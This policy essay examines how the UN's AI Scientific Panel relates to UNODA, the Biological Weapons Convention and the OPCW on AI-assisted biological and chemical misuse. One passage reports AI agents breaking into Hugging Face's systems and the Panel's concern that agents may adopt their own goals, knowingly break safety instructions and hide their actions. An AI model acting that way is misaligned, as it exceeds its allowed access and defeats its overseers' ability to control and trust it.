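The Panel's co-chairs had been blunter at the report's launch the week before. In a statement published by the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. Neither mentioned a type of weapon in these statements, but The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* named biological threats, fraud and cyberattacks in its one-line summary. The report contains much less on biology than a reader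 of that summary would expect.

In Geneva, the speakers covered in the news focused on other harms. Secretary-General Guterres set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. On safety, he stressed protecting children from manipulation and abuse, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, spoke about the "dark" side of AI and gave figures on sexual deepfakes, nearly all of which target women and girls. Representatives of governments, companies and universities emphasised flexible rules, the digital divide, cooperation on technology and human rights.

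Neither of Xinhua's reports mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or catastrophic misuse. Someone may still have raised them, because delegations from more than 160 countries spoke in plenary sessions, thematic discussions and side events, and a news agency reports only a small part of such a meeting. But if a major government or AI company had made the subject a priority, the coverage would probably have mentioned it.

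The Preliminary Report gave delegates little reason to discuss biological misuse. Staff preparing a minister's speech could take figures on languages, jobs, deepfakes or computing power from the report, but on this subject they would have found an unsourced sentence describing the risk as poorly understood. Many governments also feel other concerns more directly. A country without computing power or trained engineers has an obvious interest in asking for both, and the meeting's programme encouraged it to do so.

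### What the co-chairs kept

In their summary of the Dialogue, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build real capacity;
- countries remain divided in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, so they need investment and cooperation;
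- human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

These four areas do not include weapons, malicious use or catastrophic risk. More surprisingly, they do not contain the words "safe" or "safety", although safety was one of the Dialogue's themes and the first of Guterres's priorities. Protecting children from harm is the only specific safety goal that remains.

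The co-chairs were looking for points on which participants were converging, so a subject could be missing because speakers disagreed about it rather than ignored it. Governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and whether the UN should do anything about it. The four areas are the kind of points that nearly every delegation could support, including those that had come mainly to ask for investment.

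The choice still matters because, according to CADE, the summary sets the direction for the next Dialogue, and governments will then try to agree on common understandings for the review of the Compact. A diplomat who wants those understandings to cover biological misuse cannot point to any of the four areas as a precedent. The closest is the reference to weighing risks, which is too general to help much.

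### A brief on AI agents

The Preliminary Report lists topics for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety, whether governance instruments work, and AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. Biological and chemical misuse is not among them, even though the report has just identified it as one of seven gaps in the evidence. The environment and governance instruments are also among those gaps, and the Panel did plan briefs on them.

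The list was not meant to be complete, and the first brief, in September, covered a subject that was not on it, the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Bengio said in a United Nations press release that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

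The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they were doing. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

This brief does not cover biological or chemical misuse. The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition excludes a terrorist who gets useful advice from a chatbot, because the terrorist is still directing it. Some of the remedies would suit both problems, however. The brief reviews how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. AI companies could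 report serious attempts to obtain help with a weapon much as airlines report near misses.

The members were also willing to write about security. In the brief, they suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's usual term for States protecting one another from threats to peace. If they could say this about escaped software agents without exceeding a non-military mandate, they could also say it about a privately made pathogen.

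The Panel's speed was also encouraging. It published the brief within months of the incident, without waiting for an edited version, so that leaders would have it during their annual meeting in New York. But the brief came after the incident, and for biological misuse the equivalent might be an outbreak, which an assessment written afterwards would be too late to help prevent. The Panel's members themselves warned in July that by the time evidence on AI exists, it may be too late to act. They could instead write a brief after a new laboratory trial, a foiled plot, or a developer's announcement that one of its models had reached a higher threshold for biological weapons.

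No brief on biological or chemical misuse appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### The report due in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The Panel's first full annual report should be ready to inform it, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its* (2026). The Panel's members have said they will consult outside experts more widely before then, which gives specialists in biosecurity and chemistry a chance to contribute.

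The members could improve greatly on the Preliminary Report in just a few pages. They could separate chemical from biological misuse, and help for beginners from help for trained scientists, because the evidence differs for each. They could name the studies behind their claim about expertise or withdraw the claim. They might also explain what research would narrow the uncertainty, such as trials with newer models or with people who already have some laboratory training.

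They cannot run such trials themselves, so their conclusions will depend on what universities, companies and government institutes publish in time. By May 2027, the models that the 153 novices used will be almost two years old.

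## Whether these bodies are connected to the Office for Disarmament Affairs and the weapons treaties

The Panel's members are AI specialists, so they will need outside expertise to write about biological or chemical weapons. UNODA, the OPCW in The Hague and the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) all have staff who work on these weapons every day. Resolution 79/325, which created the Panel, mentions neither the BWC nor the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Any connection therefore depends on who staffs the Panel, which reports cite one another, and whether governments carry findings from one meeting to the next.

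### Who staffs and pays for the Panel's secretariat

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), part of the UN Secretariat, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Preliminary Report lists at the end 21 people who supported the Panel. ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, was the coordinator, and eight of his staff handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the UN University helped with drafting and editing. The other nine were rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office, and one each from the UN's industrial development agency and its Department of Peace Operations.

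UNODA, the OPCW, the BWC's support unit and the World Health Organization are not on the list. The list covers only the team behind one report, and a UNODA official could have commented on a draft informally without being named in the acknowledgements.

The Preliminary Report's strengths roughly match the work of the rapporteurs' employers. These included UNESCO, which works on education and culture, and the human rights office, and the report has long passages on languages, children and human rights. The only rapporteur from a security department came from Peace Operations, which runs missions in conflict zones and has no particular expertise in laboratories or toxic chemicals. This probably contributed to the report's thin coverage of biological misuse, but the members' own backgrounds probably mattered more, since the members were responsible for the content.

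The Panel has rules to protect that responsibility. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else, and the drafting staff take their direction on content from the Panel. A rapporteur from UNODA could therefore explain what the weapons treaties require without any say over the Panel's conclusions.

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, funded the secretariat. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without their financial and in-kind help. A new post for a weapons specialist would probably need a donor too, but borrowing someone from UNODA, as the Panel has borrowed people from UNESCO, would cost much less.

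UNODA's role in the UN's wider coordination on AI is less clear. Its reply to the Chief Executives Board's 2024 survey shows some contact, but does not show whether UNODA regularly attends meetings of the UN's inter-agency group on AI or has raised biological weapons there.

### UNODA's report on science and disarmament

UNODA already writes about AI and biological weapons, but for a different set of diplomats. Its report on science and technology goes to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and has had the subject on its agenda since 1988. UNODA recounts that the Assembly agreed in 1990 that the international community should be better placed to follow technological change, and in 2017 asked the Secretary-General for a report on current developments. In the Pact, governments asked him to continue these reports. The UN's progress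 page on that commitment, *Action 27(e)*, names UNODA as the office in charge.

The 2025 edition of the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* has much more on the subject than the Panel's report of a year later. It distinguishes biological design tools, which may help people develop agents that evade export controls and other safeguards, from large language models, which may help them find materials and information. It also mentions "cloud laboratories", where customers run experiments remotely. These could greatly help beginners, who often lack practical skill.

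UNODA was more careful than the Panel about AI's effect on the expertise needed to develop biological weapons. It wrote that AI might affect the training required, "potentially lowering the expertise threshold for development". The Panel treated this effect as already shown by studies, which it did not name. UNODA did give sources for its discussion of AI and biology, but its two references for developers' risk assessments dated from January 2024, and one came from RAND, which does not sell AI models. By July 2025, newer models had replaced the ones in those two studies.

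The United Nations report also covers chemistry, about which the Panel said almost nothing. UNODA observed that language models were getting better at planning and automating chemical work, and that more specialised tools could predict the properties of molecules. Misuse of these tools could make it harder to prevent the development of chemical weapons, but they could also help with verification by improving forensic work.

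UNODA published this edition on 22 July 2025, five weeks before the Assembly created the Panel, so it could not have cited the Panel's work. It cited the Global Digital Compact and the Advisory Body in a section on digital divides, when discussing skills, internet access and the proposed fund for poorer countries, but mentioned neither in the section on biology and chemistry. UNODA evidently knew about the UN's work on civilian AI and treated it mainly as development policy.

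None of the Panel's passages on biological or chemical misuse cites UNODA's report, although it is a UN document on the same question and came out a year earlier.

The 2026 edition was UNODA's first opportunity to use the Panel's findings. The UN's progress page still marked the work as not started, with a deadline of 31 August 2026, but UNODA's *General Assembly First Committee eighty-first session* (2026) lists the finished report as A/81/246. The listing does not show whether UNODA used anything the Panel had written. The Pact's request for these reports does not include consulting the Panel.

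Disarmament diplomats could also receive the Panel's findings through two other reports on the committee's 2026 list, one on preventing terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and one on cooperation between the UN and the OPCW. The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters has carried out a foresight exercise looking as far ahead as 2045. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) describes the task as including how new technologies interact with existing weapons and how the disarmament machinery could respond.

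UNODA also supports separate talks on military AI. According to UNODA, the Assembly asked it in resolution 80/58 of December 2025 to help run informal exchanges in Geneva and to write a factual summary. These talks give UNODA a formal role in policy on military AI, while its science report also covers civilian chatbots and design tools.

UNODA's 2025 report comes close to describing the gap between the UN's work on AI governance and its work on disarmament. It noted that governments had discussed individual technologies in many forums but had paid less attention to how technologies combine. It recommended that governments identify forums for discussing such combinations. AI combined with biology is an obvious example. The Dialogue could be such a forum for civilian AI, but the recommendation predates it.

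### The BWC's unfinished science body

The BWC has no permanent group of scientists that could receive the Panel's findings. The International Science Council (2025), a federation of scientific organisations, notes that the treaty has relied on temporary expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. This arrangement most disadvantages countries with few scientists of their own.

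In 2022 the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to develop two mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to support international cooperation. The BWC Working Group must first recommend how to set up each mechanism, and its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes this condition for the cooperation mechanism. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block its recommendations.

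The BWC Working Group made slow progress. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, says that by August 2026 the group had spent 50 working days on substance and had ten left. CBW Events noted that a collected draft in August 2025 left out both mechanisms because the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, was negotiating them separately. It described the progress made by the end of the February 2026 session as modest.

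By the end of August, negotiators had provisionally settled most of the design of the scientific mechanism. It would consist of a Review Group open to all States parties and a smaller Reporting Committee. In February they had limited the committee to 25 members (CBW Events, *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice*, 2026). Working groups could study particular subjects for a fixed time. Governments would receive a report every year and a compilation at each five-yearly review conference.

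Annual reporting was an important gain for a subject like AI. Some delegations had wanted only the review conference to consider the reports. Governments could then have received an assessment of AI models several years after those models had gone out of use.

The design is well suited to handling a finding from the Panel. A temporary working group on AI could compare the finding with other evidence, and the Reporting Committee could explain what it meant for the treaty. Members of both the committee and the Panel would serve as individuals, so they could talk to each other without negotiating on behalf of governments. In February, delegations still disagreed about whether the committee's members would be fully independent. Some wanted a departing member's government to choose the replacement, while many preferred to leave the choice to the mechanism's chair. CBW Events remarked that the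 first option made the experts look like government representatives.

Meyer raised AI when he opened the August session of the negotiations, citing recent reports that people had used it to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' collective capacity to prevent their misuse, and said that closing it was the reason for the group's work. The daily reports from that session do not mention the UN's AI Panel, which had presented its first findings in the same city six weeks earlier. Most of the bargaining took place in small closed groups, so someone may have raised the Panel there.

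Secretary-General Guterres linked AI to the treaty on 7 December 2026, in a video message to the group's last session. He said that AI and other tools were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported him saying that the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance. Neither article reports him mentioning the Panel, although he had proposed all 40 of its members.

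The group still had difficult issues to settle when that session opened. After the August meeting, the BWC's support unit calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, either formally or in informal talks. But all of that agreement is provisional until governments accept the whole document. They could still disagree about trade restrictions, about who may pay for cooperation, and about whether the new bodies must decide by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States had opposed references to fair representation of regions and of men and women among the experts, and had questioned language on legally binding verification.

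The session is due to end on 11 December, and the treaty's members will hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December. If they agree, the review conference in 2027 could create the scientific body. Meyer wanted it to begin then, because otherwise some decisions might not take effect until after the next conference, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process risked "imploding" and four years of work could be lost. CBW Events reported that some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Scientific advice under the protocol could help investigators after an attack. But the protocol covers only the use of biological weapons, so it would be a poor forum for discussing whether a chatbot was helping someone prepare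 one.

### Scientists at the OPCW

For chemical weapons, the Panel would already have a counterpart in the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The Board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity, with rotating terms and an informal balance of regions and of men and women.

The OPCW's board has shared its experience with BWC diplomats. On 20 and 21 August 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the BWC's support unit held two discussions alongside the working group. In the discussion on scientific advice, speakers drew on the work of the OPCW's board, the International Science Council and the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the AI Panel. UNIDIR (2026) reports two lessons that the Panel could also use: a report that openly records disagreement among scientists can be more useful than one that hides it, and diplomats need short briefs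 they can understand.

These discussions are the clearest example of UN science advisers and weapons-treaty scientists working on a common problem. UNIDIR's summary doesn't mention the AI Panel, but it covers only two events about one treaty, so the OPCW and the Panel may still have had contact. UNIDIR and a four-person support unit arranged these meetings alongside a conference, which shows that such contact needs no new mandate.

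The Panel has written very little about chemical misuse, so it would currently have little to send to the OPCW in The Hague. UNODA's 2025 report explains why chemists might want more, since AI could help both those who make chemical weapons and those who look for them. The OPCW also has relevant facilities, including the Centre for Chemistry and Technology it opened in 2023, where staff support training and scientific cooperation.

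If any organisation could link a warning about AI to practical controls, it would be the OPCW. Its inspectors have no powers over the AI model itself, but the organisation could warn its members that untrained people had become more capable, help them improve detection, and ask their National Authorities whether domestic law was adequate.

### Where a finding would stop

Suppose that in early 2027 a university publishes a large trial of a new civilian chatbot. Beginners who used it completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks twice as often as those who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The tasks resembled some of the work involved in making a biological weapon, as did those in the 2025 trial with 153 novices. The chatbot is publicly available, and nobody has yet misused it.

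The Panel could take up this finding, since the product is civilian and the possible attackers are private people. Its members could check the trial's methods, compare it with earlier studies and publish a thematic brief within months, as they did after the Hugging Face incident. They could call the evidence strong, but their mandate would not let them tell the developer to withdraw the model or tell governments to restrict it.

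After that, the only route set out in writing is the Dialogue, where the Panel presents its annual report. At the May 2027 Dialogue in New York, delegates could discuss the trial, and the co-chairs might mention it in their summary. No government or company would have to do anything as a result. No rule would require ODET to forward the brief to UNODA, the BWC's support unit or the OPCW, though officials there could read it online.

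| Who might act | What they could do with the finding | What would limit them |
|---|---|---|
| UNODA | Put it in the next science report and explain it to diplomats | Cannot require governments or companies to act |
| BWC members | Discuss it if a government brings it to a meeting | No inspectors, and no permanent scientific body yet |
| OPCW, if the trial concerned chemicals | Ask its scientific board for advice and alert National Authorities | Cannot inspect a chatbot as if it were a chemical plant |
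| Security Council's 1540 committee | Ask governments whether their laws cover such help | Relies on governments' own reports |
| Security Council | Require every State to control such models | Any permanent member can veto a resolution |
| Government of the developer's country | Restrict the model's sale or release by law | Cannot recall copies that people have downloaded |
| The developer | Add safeguards or withdraw the model from its own servers | Same, if it has released the model for download |

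The finding would therefore go no further than publication unless a government chose to pursue it. Many governments would struggle to do so, because a technology ministry may send the delegates to the Dialogue while disarmament diplomats follow the BWC. CBW Events noted that, in August, several countries had only one person available for most of the BWC session and could not follow all of the small-group talks. A delegate working alone is unlikely to have read a brief from an AI panel in New York.

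Reporting through UNODA would be slow. Its science report comes out in the summer for the First Committee, which meets in October and November. The committee's diplomats would learn about a trial from early 2027 roughly half a year later, by which time the developer would probably have released a new model. The committee could then recommend a resolution to the General Assembly, but the resolution would only make recommendations.

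The fastest response would come from the developer and its home government, without the UN. The developer would probably learn of the trial on the day it came out, and its government soon afterwards. Both could act within days if they wanted to. A UN connection matters more for countries that cannot test models themselves, and for a downloadable model, because people could use it anywhere and no single government could withdraw it. Even if nobody could control the model, a clear warning from a trusted scientific body could help these countries if it came in time for them to strengthen controls on laboratory supplies or prepare their hospitals.

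If the trial involved a specialised design tool and trained scientists, the non-military clause might make the Panel hesitate longer, but the BWC's members could discuss the trial freely.

### Proposals for a connection

Most proposals for closer international work on AI and biology are not designed around the Panel. O'Prey and Teran, reporting on the exercise with a fictional pandemic, concluded that governments need an official international forum to assess these risks and coordinate their response. They also recommended a global platform for sharing good safeguards. Either could be inside or outside the UN.

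INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks governments to consider a mechanism under the Biological Weapons Convention that would give them expert support on AI-related hazards. It also recommends that each government name an official technical contact for AI and biological risks, and that governments share information about threats to support counter-terrorism. INHR, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, developed the recommendations from talks that included American, Chinese and Russian participants. Their endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre.

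If each country's technical contact were one office that dealt with both AI safety and biological security, that office could receive a brief from the Panel and raise it at a BWC meeting. A new UN committee might not provide that link. INHR does not mention the Panel, but its proposal would work with it. The proposal would do little for a country that simply gave the title of technical contact to an official who already had too much to do.

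The Panel's existing rules allow several smaller steps. UNODA could lend it a rapporteur, and the Panel could invite members of the OPCW's board to advise one of its working groups. Once the BWC has its own committee, some experts could advise both that committee and the Panel. UNIDIR's August discussions identified other people who could help, including a RAND team that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk, so the Panel would not have to develop its own method for doing so.

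A joint brief would be more ambitious. The Panel could assess a model's capabilities, and treaty experts could explain what governments are already obliged to do about them. Governments could request one, since the Panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member States. But two groups would have to approve every sentence, and the BWC's experts work under a treaty whose members still disagree about how much should require consensus. Two short papers, published together under separate names, would be quicker.

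Sending observers would be the simplest way to keep officials informed. UNODA and OPCW staff could attend the Dialogue's sessions on safe AI, and the Panel's co-chairs could speak at the BWC's annual meeting. This would not require a signed agreement, and diplomats could question the scientists. But observers cannot make anyone follow up, so this option would be most useful to governments that already cared about the subject.

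### Objections

A critic could argue that any partnership with a disarmament office would fall outside the Panel's non-military mandate. This objection is fairly weak for private misuse, which the Panel already counts among its evidence gaps. The Department of Peace Operations, whose missions include soldiers, has also already supplied a rapporteur. A government that wanted to restrict the Panel could still object to a joint paper, so it would be safer to state in a written agreement that the work covers only private misuse of civilian AI.

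Secrecy is a more practical problem. Companies do not publish all the details of their biological tests, police and intelligence agencies protect their sources, and OPCW inspectors see commercial secrets in private plants. The Panel works from existing research and needs to show readers where its claims come from. If it relied on confidential material, outsiders could not check its conclusions. The Panel could avoid this by exchanging only public evidence with treaty bodies, but it would then miss some of the most relevant tests.

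The danger of spreading harmful information deserves more weight. A brief that named the model that helped beginners most, and the tasks it helped with, would be useful to attackers as well as governments. INHR saw a related danger in testing, and advised against confirming a risk in the laboratory if doing so could create something dangerous. It suggested safe substitute experiments instead. The Panel could likewise report the size of an effect and the reliability of the evidence, but leave out the details of the tasks.

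Leaving out the model's name would be harder, because governments could not easily act on a warning about an unnamed model. But naming a downloadable model could lead more people to download it. If the model ran on a company's own servers, the Panel could delay publication until the developer had fixed the problem. Nobody can fix the copies of a downloadable model already in use, so the Panel's members would have to decide whether the warning was worth the publicity it would give the model.

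The risk of politicisation is the strongest reason for the Panel to keep some distance from the weapons treaties. Arguments about the BWC often have little to do with new science and concern trade sanctions, denied exports or Russia's demand for reports on military laboratories abroad. Governments could quickly use a finding about an American chatbot in those disputes. Ukraine's abstention over the expert nominated by Russia was an early sign that such disputes could reach the Panel. If governments saw the Panel as taking sides over biological weapons, they might also trust it less on employment or children's safety.

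Keeping the Panel's conclusions separate from the diplomats' response would reduce that danger. The Panel could send its public findings to UNODA and the treaty bodies and answer technical questions, but only governments would decide whether anyone had broken a treaty. This would require little more than a contact person in each office. ODET and UNODA both belong to the Secretariat, so the next Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027, could ask each to appoint one without waiting for the General Assembly.
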